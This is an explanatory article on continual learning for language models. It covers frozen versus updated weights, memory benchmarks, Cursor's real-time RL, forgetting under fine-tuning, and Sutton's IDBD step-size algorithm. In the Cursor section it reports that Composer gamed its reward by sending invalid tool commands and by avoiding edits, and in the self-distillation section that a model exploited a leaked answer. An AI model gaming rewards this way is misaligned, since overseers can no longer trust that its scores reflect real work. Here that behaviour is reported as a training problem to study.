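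Arjun Karanam, who co-founded another startup, Trajectory, compares today's models to the mathematician Terence Tao on his first day at an accounting firm. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, he sorts lessons by how widely they apply to decide where each should be stored. If every user's agent keeps misusing the same tool, the developer should train the fix into the weights. If one user never wants the agent to delegate work, that preference belongs in the context. A fact such as a company's removal from a stock exchange should go into the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and information. Karanam would like software to make these decisions automatically. He sees continual learning as something the whole system does. By that definition, Sutton's point that the weights never change would not settle whether an assistant learns.

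Trajectory is also working on the quality of feedback. Patel pictures a user in late 2027 giving an AI colleague a thumbs up at the end of the week, after which the model absorbs what it learned. Karanam says such ratings are very noisy. People who use coding agents accept nearly everything and notice five changes later that something has broken. He would rather have the model learn from what users edit, undo or retry, since a correction also shows it what it should have done.

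Real work has another drawback, which is that it happens only once. A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task many times, often 16, and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The training program then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. A model can't negotiate the same deal 16 times with a real client, and with only one attempt the reward equals the average, so the advantage is always zero. Sequoia Capital's summary of a November 2026 interview with Karanam's co-founder Ronak Malde describes a variant that learns from single attempts. Any such method has to compare the reward with something other than that average. Malde calls today's agents "pseudo continual learning" because developers update them offline, in batches.

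### Why a developer might want a frozen model

Even if updates did no damage, developers would have reasons to freeze a model before releasing it. A company can test a set of weights and then sell access to that same set, knowing that the test results apply to the version customers use. If the weights change after testing, that is no longer true. Freezing also makes faults easier to repair. Engineers can run the same input through the same weights to see what went wrong, and if a new version behaves badly, the company can return to the old one. If a model learns continuously, restoring an earlier copy also erases anything useful it has learned since.

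Users can also do harm. Suppose the courier network accepted corrections from customers, and one customer reported three times that an ordinary parcel cost nothing. With a step size of 0.5, the basic weight would fall from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the network would quote everybody else 25 cents. If the network were frozen and kept the reports in that customer's context, only that customer would see the wrong price. Shared weights can also spread secrets, since a model that has learned from one law firm's contracts may reproduce parts of them for another firm.

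The startups have partial answers. Engram's adapters keep each team's knowledge separate, and an engineer can remove a bad adapter without changing the underlying model. Karanam suggests training on artificial data that statistically resembles customers' data instead of on the customers' data itself. Companies can also still test models that they update regularly. According to O'Neill, Cursor evaluates a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it has improved.

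A benchmark tests only what its designers thought of, so it could miss that a model has become more willing to help with a cyberattack while getting better at programming. Somebody would have to repeat the safety tests after every update and for every personal copy. Biderman imagines hundreds of millions of personalised models, far more than people could examine by hand.

Sutton accepts that freezing a language model is useful. He told Huang and Lin that developers make sure the model's knowledge is correct during post-training, and freezing keeps it correct. But human minds change all the time, and something in them keeps their knowledge organised and stops it "drifting off into crazy land". Oak Lab's greatest ambition is to build a mind that can maintain itself in this way.

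So far this is only an ambition, and achieving it would address only part of the worry. An agent that compares its predictions with experience can discover that it was wrong about the location of a depot, but it won't learn from that kind of experience which requests to refuse. An agent can also be perfectly coherent and still have aims that its owners would never have approved. For a company that is responsible for what its model does, being able to test the weights and know that they won't change is worth giving up a good deal of learning.

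### Whether the large laboratories can follow

Javed has a different explanation for why the big companies don't build systems like Oak Lab's. He says they are stuck in "a local minima". At a local minimum, every small change makes a system perform worse, even when a very different system would perform much better. Javed expects a new kind of algorithm to perform worse before it performs better, and thinks the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that.

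Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who co-led pre-training for Google's Gemini models, say something similar. They now run a startup called Core Automation. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of their July 2026 interview, they think the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has gone as far as it can. They also think the largest laboratories won't pursue alternatives while they are racing to build coding agents. As evidence that in-context learning runs out quickly, they point to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has to compress its context after about 20 minutes. Codex loses detail when this happens, but it keeps working from the compressed version.

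Tworek and Anil have worked inside the laboratories, which makes their complaint more credible than Javed's. But Oak Lab and Core Automation would both struggle to raise money if investors thought Google or OpenAI was about to do the same thing.

Javed's claim that it is "not possible" for large laboratories to take this path is too strong. Google published research on continual learning, Nested Learning, in 2025, although that doesn't show it would risk its next main model on the idea. A big company can let one team work for years on something that performs badly while another team sells the existing product. What happened to Sutton's DeepMind office in Alberta shows that a company can give this kind of support and later withdraw it.

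Biderman's version of the complaint is more moderate and more convincing. He says all the leading laboratories are thinking about memory and continual learning, but they put most of their money and talent into making one general model more capable and treat memory more as product work. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said these areas need new breakthroughs. If Biderman's account is right, the laboratories have chosen their priorities and could change them once somebody showed that another method worked.

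The critics disagree about what that method would have to fix. Tworek and Anil blame the architecture. Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle and suspects the training objective, meaning what an update after a particular session should optimize for. Sutton and Javed blame the learning algorithm.

### Where the two sides expect different facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments could settle:

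- **How far can context, notes and occasional updates take a released model?** If they can carry it through months of a real job, there is little need for weights that change all the time. Sutton and Javed expect them to fall short.
- **Can a pretrained model take hundreds or thousands of small updates and keep what it knew?** Patel, Engram and Trajectory are counting on it. Javed doubts it, unless the model trained with the new algorithms from the start.
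- **Does long training use up a network's ability to learn?** Millidge said that a base model eventually levels off if people keep training it, which is why they train new ones. If that decline is inevitable, a pretrained model is a poor place to start a lifetime of learning. If new random units can prevent it, the case for regular retraining becomes much weaker.
- **Can a system learn well from one person's experience, as it arrives, at an affordable cost?** Most jobs supply far less data than Cursor's pooled updates use.
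- **Can practice in a simulated world make up for scarce experience in the real one?** The laboratories are spending heavily on the assumption that it can, and Sutton calls synthetic data a big mistake.

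## How much deployed language models learn today

Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts that it was weird to think anyone could get PhD-level expertise "out of something that doesn't learn at all anymore". Mathematics is the hardest case for him to explain.

In 2025, Patel reminded Sutton that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that can solve Olympiad problems has kept a lot of expertise from its training, although those problems aren't research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

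Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about learning on the job. Sutton told the hosts that in mathematics "we know what the operators are" and gave the example of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A program that can compute the exact result of each step doesn't have to learn a model of its world first.

In the September discussion with Patel, Millidge said people keep expecting an AI that can solve hard maths problems to be amazing, but then it solves them and has less impact than they imagined. Schulman agreed, saying that a new model amazes people and then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He blamed the model's weaker judgement and its trouble checking its own work. Frozen weights could add to the effect, because they store nothing new about the user during that month, even as the user learns a great deal about the model's faults.

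Patel takes both the progress and the disappointment seriously. Eleven days after his prediction about superintelligence, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeated his older view that models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive at work.

### What models learn from context and notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn on the job, using six tasks at which experience helps. The tasks are in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database querying, sales forecasting and poker. Each is a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure, which a model couldn't have picked up in training.

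In the database job, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The column names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes its table names and some of its formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

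A strong model might do well at all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without it) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without it)

Suppose a system averages 0.4 out of 1 with fresh starts and 0.55 with experience. It has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.6, or 25%.

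The study tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026. None of the systems changed any weights, but the systems differed in how they kept their experience. The simplest left the whole history in the model's context. Another had the model update a notepad at every turn. Mem0, a memory program, extracted facts from each step and retrieved the ten most relevant ones for the next. ACE revised a playbook of lessons after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compressed it as it grew.

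| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
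| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

All twelve systems learned something with frozen weights, but even the best made only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. ACE clearly fits that conclusion, since it cost more than any other system and gained little, but Mem0 matched full context on the same model at almost the same price. Opus 4.7 gained no more than Sonnet 4.6, despite being more expensive.

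Learning varied widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. In the radio job, an agent studies 90 scans of a frequency band and reports which parts are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so the agent has to remember the ones it can't currently detect. The top-ranked system got steadily better at this job, and it had improved at sales forecasting by the third problem. It learned almost nothing in the job based on disease studies. The experts had agreed that this job offered something to learn, but coincidental patterns in the data seem to have misled every system.

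In the database job, agents often formed a wrong belief about the data early on and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues also looked separately at the first problem after each change in conditions, where an agent can rely only on what it learned earlier. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no gain on those problems. Most of their learning came from repeated exposure to similar problems and didn't carry over to the new conditions. GPT-5.4 seems to have failed to use the earlier history rather than lost it, because that history stayed in its context for as long as there was room.

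A model can also damage its notes by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when their written lessons came from a stream of updates than when the lessons came from the whole batch of experiences at once. The courier network had the same trouble when it learned from one parcel at a time. No weights changed in the experiment with notes, so storing knowledge as text doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

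Lessons can also interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds with several recurring families of task. A lesson from one family could make the agent worse at the others. When each family got its own store of lessons, the average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger trial of 27 randomly ordered sequences, agents with separate stores scored 0.063 higher than agents with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than no updating at all.

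Sharing memories can also help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents a common pool of memories from different kinds of programming, and their average score on six benchmarks improved by 3.7%. The form of a lesson probably matters a good deal. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes a web-browsing agent whose early notes were simple reminders, such as looking for page links. With more experience, it wrote more elaborate rules, such as checking a page's active filters before assuming a list is complete. A rule like that could be useful on many websites, while a note about one site's menu would only get in the way on another site.

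Another benchmark, *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), varies how much an agent can reuse from earlier tasks. It covers coding, research and language reasoning. Some task sequences are arranged so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures will be useful later, while ordinary sequences offer no such guarantee. Good and bad memory designs performed almost alike on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly on the arranged ones. Memory often helped little, and sometimes did harm, on ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing. The paper reports code generation accuracies of 66.7% on an arranged sequence and 44.5% on an ordinary one. Measuring the gain from memory would require a comparison with the same agent working without memory, so the 22-point difference isn't that gain.

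The most encouraging results come from *SCLATE* (2026), which ran agents through 30 simulated workdays with ten models, several of them newer than those in Continual Learning Bench. For every model, every memory setup beat the same agent without memory. But no memory system was best for every model, and in 11 of 50 comparisons an agent did worse with an additional memory system than with the one it already had. The software around the model also made a large difference. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 59.8% in the agent program Hermes and 46.0% in Claude Code. *SCLATE* attributes the gap to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that makes the model verify its work after using a tool.

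*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Another, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, considers a similar argument, with the analogy that engineers built aeroplanes without flapping wings. The experiments support a more limited claim, that memory usually helps a frozen model. But an agent that learned from 90 scans or 30 simulated days had far less experience than the six months Patel allows a new employee. If notes get worse each time a model revises them, a longer job could be harder in ways that a bigger context wouldn't fix.

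### How Cursor updates its models

Cursor's two models, which Javed accepted as examples of continual learning, do change their weights. The company's Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how they update Composer, the model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Cursor published their account in March 2026. They had tried the method first on Tab, the autocomplete model, and found it highly effective. For Composer, it works like this:

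1. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use, and turns their responses into rewards. If a programmer keeps an edit, for instance, that counts in its favour.
2. The training program calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and makes the change.
3. The engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether it has become worse at anything important.
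4. If the results are good, they release it to users and start collecting data again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the method works best when the data come from the version being trained. If the engineers trained on data from an older version, they would be more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helped.

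In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The improvements were modest, but they came from real programmers, and Cursor finds programmers much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Both faults came from Cursor's choice of rewards, and an algorithm that never forgot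 anything would have learned them too.

Javed complained that one person can't teach such a model anything specific, because their data goes into a batch with everybody else's. Jackson and colleagues say the batches have to be large because the rewards are noisy. Suppose that programmers keep half of a model's edits. The 2.28% improvement that Jackson and colleagues measured would raise that share to 51.14%. With rewards this noisy, someone would need to see about 30,000 edits from each version to tell the two apart reliably. A programmer who received 50 edits a day would need about 20 months with each version.

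Javed is right about this method, but the limited feedback is as much of a problem as sharing one model among users. A personal copy of Composer would still have to learn from one person's accepted and rejected edits, which contain very little information. If the same programmer wrote "we never use that library", Composer could follow that one sentence for as long as it stayed in context. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would at least average feedback from people who work in similar ways.

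It is also unclear how long one set of weights can keep learning this way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a later version, Composer 2.5. Cursor built it from the published weights of another company's model, Kimi 2.5, which it trained further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions. Composer 2.5 therefore did not start from Composer 1.5's updated weights, and what Composer 1.5 had learned could have carried over only indirectly, for example through the training data.

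### Forgetting in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a language model means training the finished model further on a smaller set of material. Researchers have measured how much models forget in the process, and the amount depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its own. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two and found that reinforcement learning consistently forgot less, even when both methods had made the model equally good at the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from where it started. They measured this with the KL divergence, which for a single question is

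KL divergence = sum over possible answers of new probability × log₂ (new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model can correctly write an express price as either "$5" or "five dollars". Before training, it writes "$5" 20% of the time, "five dollars" 2% of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms. If it removes the wrong answers without changing the ratio between the right ones, the model will write "$5" about 91% of the time, and its divergence from the original model will be 2.2 bits. If the original model is instead fine-tuned on examples that all read "five dollars" until it writes only that, the divergence will be 5.6 bits. Both trained models are always right, but the fine-tuned one has changed far more.

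The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* explains why this happens. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the training examples regardless of where the model starts, and nothing in the method favours a solution close to that starting point. In principle, then, a developer could fine-tune a model on examples close to what it already writes and lose little. Shenfeld and colleagues also attribute the difference to how far training moves the model, not to reinforcement learning as such.

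Staying close to the original model limits what the model can learn. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes gives it, so a model that never guesses the new courier price will never be rewarded for it. This may explain O'Neill's finding, reported by 张, that such updates add little new knowledge.

Self-distillation, the method Patel favours, is meant to add knowledge while changing the model less. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a version of it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The host of *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training*, a discussion with researchers behind the work, said it let one model learn several skills in turn without forgetting the earlier ones, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed to do. A related method reached the same accuracy as the reinforcement learning method GRPO in a sixth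 of the time, with reasoning up to 11 times shorter.

This finding and O'Neill's experience of forgetting after hundreds of small updates could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Learning a few skills in turn, each from plenty of examples, is much easier than learning hundreds of small lessons from one company's work. An assistant that learned something every day would reach hundreds of updates within a year. O'Neill's remark is based on practical experience rather than a published measurement, but he runs model training at a company that does this for customers.

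*Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) describes Trajectory's attempts to use self-distillation on models with 120 billion to a trillion weights. At around 120 billion weights, training became unstable on long tasks, in which the model used its tools 50 to 100 times. The student drifts away from what the teacher would do, and the teacher's corrections then push it to change course at every step. Eventually, the student fills its reasoning with words like "wait" and "maybe" and stops making progress.

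The teacher can also reveal too much. In one of Malde's examples, the hint revealed that a calculation's answer was 000, and the model learned to start from the answer and work backwards. Trajectory now uses a language model to rewrite hints, so that "the user's login token has expired" becomes advice to look at the logs. Trajectory also gives less weight to steps where student and teacher diverge widely. Malde said that a 120-billion-weight model did better on a set of long office tasks with these changes than with reinforcement learning, though he gave no scores.

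Another approach, used by LoRA, is to limit which weights an update can change. LoRA leaves the original weights intact, but its correction applies to everything the model reads, so it can worsen answers unrelated to the new material. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which makes it sound safer than it is.

Engram's Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a large table of memory entries and uses only a few of them for each token. To teach it a new fact, they change only the entries that are used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. According to a reader's comment in a web discussion, *The Continual Learning Problem*, performance dropped by 11% with this method, compared with 71% with LoRA. This supports Sutton's idea that most weights should hardly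 change when a model learns from a new example. But their method picks the weights by a fixed rule, whereas Sutton wants the network to learn a step size for each one.

Developers can also mix old training data into the new, which Transformer lists among the workarounds companies use now. This works for a developer who has the old data and enough computing power to train on it again, but an assistant learning from one person has neither.

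Even a model that kept its old answers might lose the ability to use them together. An essay published by O'Neill's company Baseten (2026) includes Beren Millidge's argument for why learning and long-term memory conflict. On this view, a memory works like a pointer to a pattern spread across many units. If further learning changes the pattern, the pointer leads to the wrong place. The same could happen between two parts of a network. If one part changes the signal it sends for danger while another still responds only to the old signal, the second part no longer detects the warning, although neither has lost anything it had learned.

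The essay also explains why a general assistant is harder to update than a model with one narrow job. A model that summarises documents processes thousands of them, and its developer can write tests that cover the whole task. Baseten points out that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it forever, and that the work is too varied to list beforehand. Nearly all successful updates so far, including Cursor's, have relied on plenty of examples and a clear test.

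Context may help a model change its weights, as well as substitute for changing them. Stephanie Chan's talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* presents a test of the idea that a model can make more targeted changes to its weights if it can identify the kind of task from its context. The courier network had no way to identify the express parcel as a different kind of delivery. If it had, it could have left the basic price alone.

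All these experiments start with a model already trained in the usual way, and Javed would expect such a model to forget. Protecting old knowledge better also wouldn't stop a base model from levelling off, the separate limit Millidge described.

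## Whether a learned step size for each weight can prevent forgetting

In 1992, Sutton published an algorithm that learns a separate step size for each weight, which is the first half of his proposed solution to catastrophic forgetting. He said in Sequoia Capital's interview that with such step sizes, the change caused by a new example happens "just to the right places". This can work only if the algorithm can identify the right weights from a stream of errors alone.

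### The trouble with a single step size

Take one weight whose input is always 1, and suppose that its correct value has just changed. Each correction closes a fraction of the gap equal to the step size, so after n corrections

share of the old value left = (1 − step size)ⁿ

and the rest is the share of the new value that the weight has learned. With a step size of 0.1, 20 corrections leave 12% of the old value and teach the network 88% of the new one. With a step size of 0.01, they leave 82% and teach it 18%. The two shares always add up to one, so for a single weight, fast learning and fast forgetting are the same thing.

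Replacing a weight's old value does no harm if that value is out of date. But a network that uses one step size for all its weights also changes weights that were already right, because an error moves every weight whose input was active at the time. A large shared step size also makes the weights of irrelevant inputs fluctuate at random, which adds a little error to every prediction.

Developers usually prevent forgetting by stopping the network from learning. Degris, Javed, Sutton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that developers often lower the shared step size towards zero during training, until the network can't adapt any further.

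In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) studied how small a shared step size should be for a linear model that learns a sequence of T tasks, with a fixed number of gradient steps on each. If all the tasks have the same underlying answer, or if each answer is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best fixed step size shrinks in proportion to ln T / T. A learner that expects 10,000 tasks should therefore take steps about 50 times smaller than one that expects 100. Karpel and Soudry also found a case in which the best step size doesn't shrink toward zero as the number of tasks grows. Still, the result supports Sutton's complaint about shared step sizes, since a system with a long working life would often have to learn very little from each new thing.

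### How IDBD learns the step sizes

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, developed Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD) for a linear network with one weight per input, like the courier network. For each weight i, the algorithm learns a number bᵢ and uses exp(bᵢ) as the step size. The exponential keeps every step size positive, and adding a given amount to bᵢ multiplies the step size by the same factor whatever its size.

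For each example, the network receives inputs xᵢ and a target, and the program makes these calculations in order:

1. error = target − sum of all wᵢ × xᵢ
2. new bᵢ = old bᵢ + θ × error × xᵢ × hᵢ
3. step size αᵢ = exp(new bᵢ)
4. new wᵢ = old wᵢ + αᵢ × error × xᵢ
5. new hᵢ = old hᵢ × max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ × error × xᵢ

The fourth line is the ordinary update rule with a separate step size for each weight. The meta step size θ sets how quickly the step sizes change. The memory trace hᵢ is a fading sum of the recent corrections to weight i. It is positive if those corrections have mostly raised the weight and negative if they have mostly lowered it.

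The second line compares the latest correction with that trace. If the two have the same sign, bᵢ rises, because a weight that keeps moving in one direction should have been taking bigger steps. If the signs differ, bᵢ falls, because the weight has probably been overshooting.

This rule comes from applying gradient descent to bᵢ. The aim is to move bᵢ in the direction that reduces half the squared error. Since bᵢ affects the error only through the weights, that direction is

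error × sum over all weights j of (xⱼ × ∂wⱼ/∂bᵢ)

where ∂wⱼ/∂bᵢ is the amount by which weight j would differ now, per unit of change, if bᵢ had been slightly larger all along. Sutton's approximation is that the step size of one weight has hardly any effect on the other weights. Only the term for weight i survives, which leaves error × xᵢ × ∂wᵢ/∂bᵢ. Call that last derivative hᵢ, and the result is line 2.

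Differentiating line 4 with respect to bᵢ gives line 5. The old weight contributes the old hᵢ, and the step size contributes αᵢ × error × xᵢ. The error also changes, because a higher weight means a higher estimate. That change contributes −αᵢxᵢ² × hᵢ. The maximum in line 5 is a safeguard that stops the trace from changing sign when a step is very large.

Without the approximation, the program would have to track how every step size affects every weight, which takes a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights. IDBD needs only two extra numbers per weight, bᵢ and hᵢ. Degris and colleagues note that its computation and memory requirements grow with network size in the same way as those of commonly used methods. These requirements therefore don't explain its absence from large models.

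Two steps are enough to show the method working. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0. Each weight has a trace of 0 and a step size of 0.1, and the meta step size is also 0.1. The first example has inputs (1, 1), the second has inputs (1, −1), and the target is 1 both times.

| | First example, inputs (1, 1) | Second example, inputs (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 |
| Change in b₁ and b₂ | 0 and 0 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
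| New step sizes | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.101 and 0.099 |
| New weights | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.201 and 0.001 |
| New traces | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.191 and −0.009 |

On the first example the traces are zero, so the step sizes stay the same and both weights rise by 0.1. On the second, the network's estimate is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the error is 1 again. This error raises the first weight again, so b₁ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It lowers the second weight, so b₂ falls by the same amount. Weights of 1 and 0 would fit both examples perfectly, so only the first input matters, and the algorithm has begun to give it a larger step size than the second.

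Sutton also interpreted IDBD as a continuous form of cross-validation, the practice of testing a model on data it hasn't learned from. IDBD first tests the weights learned from earlier examples on each new example, then uses the result to adjust the step sizes.

### Tests on drifting targets

Sutton's 1992 test problem has 20 inputs, all independent random numbers. The target depends on only five of them, each with a true weight of +1 or −1. Every 20 examples, one of those five weights changes sign. A good learner should track the five changing weights and keep the other 15 at zero.

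Sutton reported that IDBD beat ordinary gradient descent and found the best step sizes. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) reran the experiment with 200,000 examples and measured an average squared error of 3.63 for ordinary gradient descent, at its best shared step size, and 1.49 for IDBD. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of 5, so ordinary gradient descent removes 27% of the error and IDBD removes 70%.

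Most deep learning programs already adjust the step for each weight, using methods such as RMSProp and Adam. They don't ask whether a different step size would have reduced the error. RMSProp divides a fixed step size by the typical size of a weight's recent gradients:

step size for weight i = fixed step size ÷ √(running average of the squared gradient)

Adam does this too, and also averages the gradients themselves. Degris and colleagues ran both on the problem with 20 inputs. All the inputs vary by the same amount and all the weights share the same error, so each weight gets a similar running average and therefore a similar step size. Both methods did slightly worse than gradient descent with a single step size. IDBD did as well as an "oracle" that already knew which 15 weights to leave at zero and used the best constant step size for the rest.

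A version with only two weights shows how each method changes the step sizes. One true weight is always 0, and the other has an even chance of flipping after every 20 examples. The best step sizes are 0 for the first and about 0.33 for the second. From three starting points, IDBD consistently moved closer to this pair. RMSProp raised or lowered both step sizes roughly together, and in two cases it ended up further from the best pair than it started.

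In another test, a single target drifts at random, and the speed of the drift, σ, changes every 50,000 steps. The observations also contain noise with a variance of 1. There is an exact formula for the best step size:

best step size = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) ÷ 2

The best step size is about 0.10 when the target barely moves (σ = 0.1), so the learner should average over many observations. It rises to 0.91 when the target moves quickly (σ = 3), and the learner should then nearly copy the latest observation. IDBD followed this changing optimum closely. RMSProp instead reduced its step size as the drift got faster, because faster drift causes larger errors and RMSProp divides the step size by a number that grows with the errors.

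These results are convincing on tracking but provide little evidence about forgetting. In the test with 20 inputs, each relevant weight flips between +1 and −1 about once every 100 examples. When a weight flips to −1, the network overwrites the +1 it had learned and has to relearn it after the weight flips back, because IDBD does not store earlier values. The score counts only errors on the current values, so it does not measure memory of earlier ones.

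IDBD also has a practical weakness because its best meta step size depends heavily on the scale of the targets. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best meta step size shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for ordinary gradient descent stayed the same. Much of this shift occurs because line 2 of the algorithm multiplies an error by a trace of past errors, so targets ten times larger make the change in bᵢ a hundred times larger. Such a sensitive setting is hard to use in a deep network, where gradients differ enormously between layers and over time. Degris and colleagues called the practical use of step-size optimization in deep networks "still an open research question".

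### From linear systems to deep networks

Javed's main contribution was *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024), which combined step-size optimization with temporal-difference learning. In temporal-difference learning, a system predicts the future and learns from the difference between its successive predictions, without waiting for the outcome. *TIDBD* (2018) had already extended IDBD to this kind of learning, but Javed and colleagues argue that it adjusted the step sizes for a different objective from the one the weights were learning, and so could fail to increase the right ones.

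SwiftTD adds two safeguards to the learned step sizes. The first depends on what Javed and colleagues call the rate of learning, the fraction of an error that one update removes. For a linear network, it is

rate of learning = sum of all αᵢ × xᵢ²

In the courier network, two step sizes of 0.5 add up to a rate of 1 for an express parcel, so a single update made the estimate exactly right. At a rate of 3, a network that predicted 0 when the answer was 20 would next predict 60. SwiftTD scales every update down so that the rate never exceeds a limit, typically 0.5. Its second safeguard reduces the step sizes themselves whenever they would have pushed the rate above that limit.

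Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on Atari games. A trained program played each game for the equivalent of two hours while SwiftTD predicted the coming rewards from the screen. SwiftTD had 112,916 inputs, each with its own weight and step size, and it learned from each frame once. It did as well as or better than the same method without the three additions in every game, and in some games its error was a tenth as large. In Pong, it gave most influence to the parts of the screen where the ball travels. Switching off step-size optimization made the results worse in all but one game. Without the limit on the rate of learning, the system failed completely in two games.

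Javed and colleagues also tried a network with one layer of learned visual features. SwiftTD again helped in almost every game, but it set the step sizes only for the last layer, because its derivation assumes a linear system. The roughly 3,600 weights that formed the features were trained in the ordinary way. Javed and colleagues say that SwiftTD also looked effective in preliminary experiments with deeper networks, but they lacked the resources to test those properly. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) extends the method from predicting rewards to choosing actions, again with a linear system.

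Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2024), in *MetaOptimize*, came closer to the networks that companies use. Their framework chooses step sizes to minimise a discounted sum of future errors:

(1 − γ) × (next error + γ × the one after + γ² × the one after that + …)

Nobody can calculate this in advance, so when an error arrives, the method estimates how earlier step sizes contributed to it and adjusts them. IDBD is a special case of this method. In principle, one can add the method to any standard training algorithm and use a single step size, one for each layer or one for each weight.

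Sharifnassab and colleagues tested only learned step sizes shared by many weights. On a small image dataset, one step size for the whole network and a separate one for each of six blocks both beat a well-tuned fixed step size. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, six step sizes were no better than one. They also trained a language model with 15 million weights on simple children's stories, using one learned step size for all the weights. This worked better than fixed step sizes and four other automatic methods, but a carefully tuned schedule did better still within the 30,000 training steps they ran.

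None of these experiments tested forgetting. The training data stayed the same throughout, and Sharifnassab and colleagues say they left continual learning for later. Their results also give some reason to doubt that using more step sizes automatically helps in a deep network, and Sutton's solution requires going from one step size, or six, to one for every weight.

*Neural Network Training via Stochastic Alternating Minimization with Trainable Step Sizes* (2025) trains a small additional network to calculate the step sizes, which can differ for each weight, row or column. IDBD calculates its step sizes without a second network.

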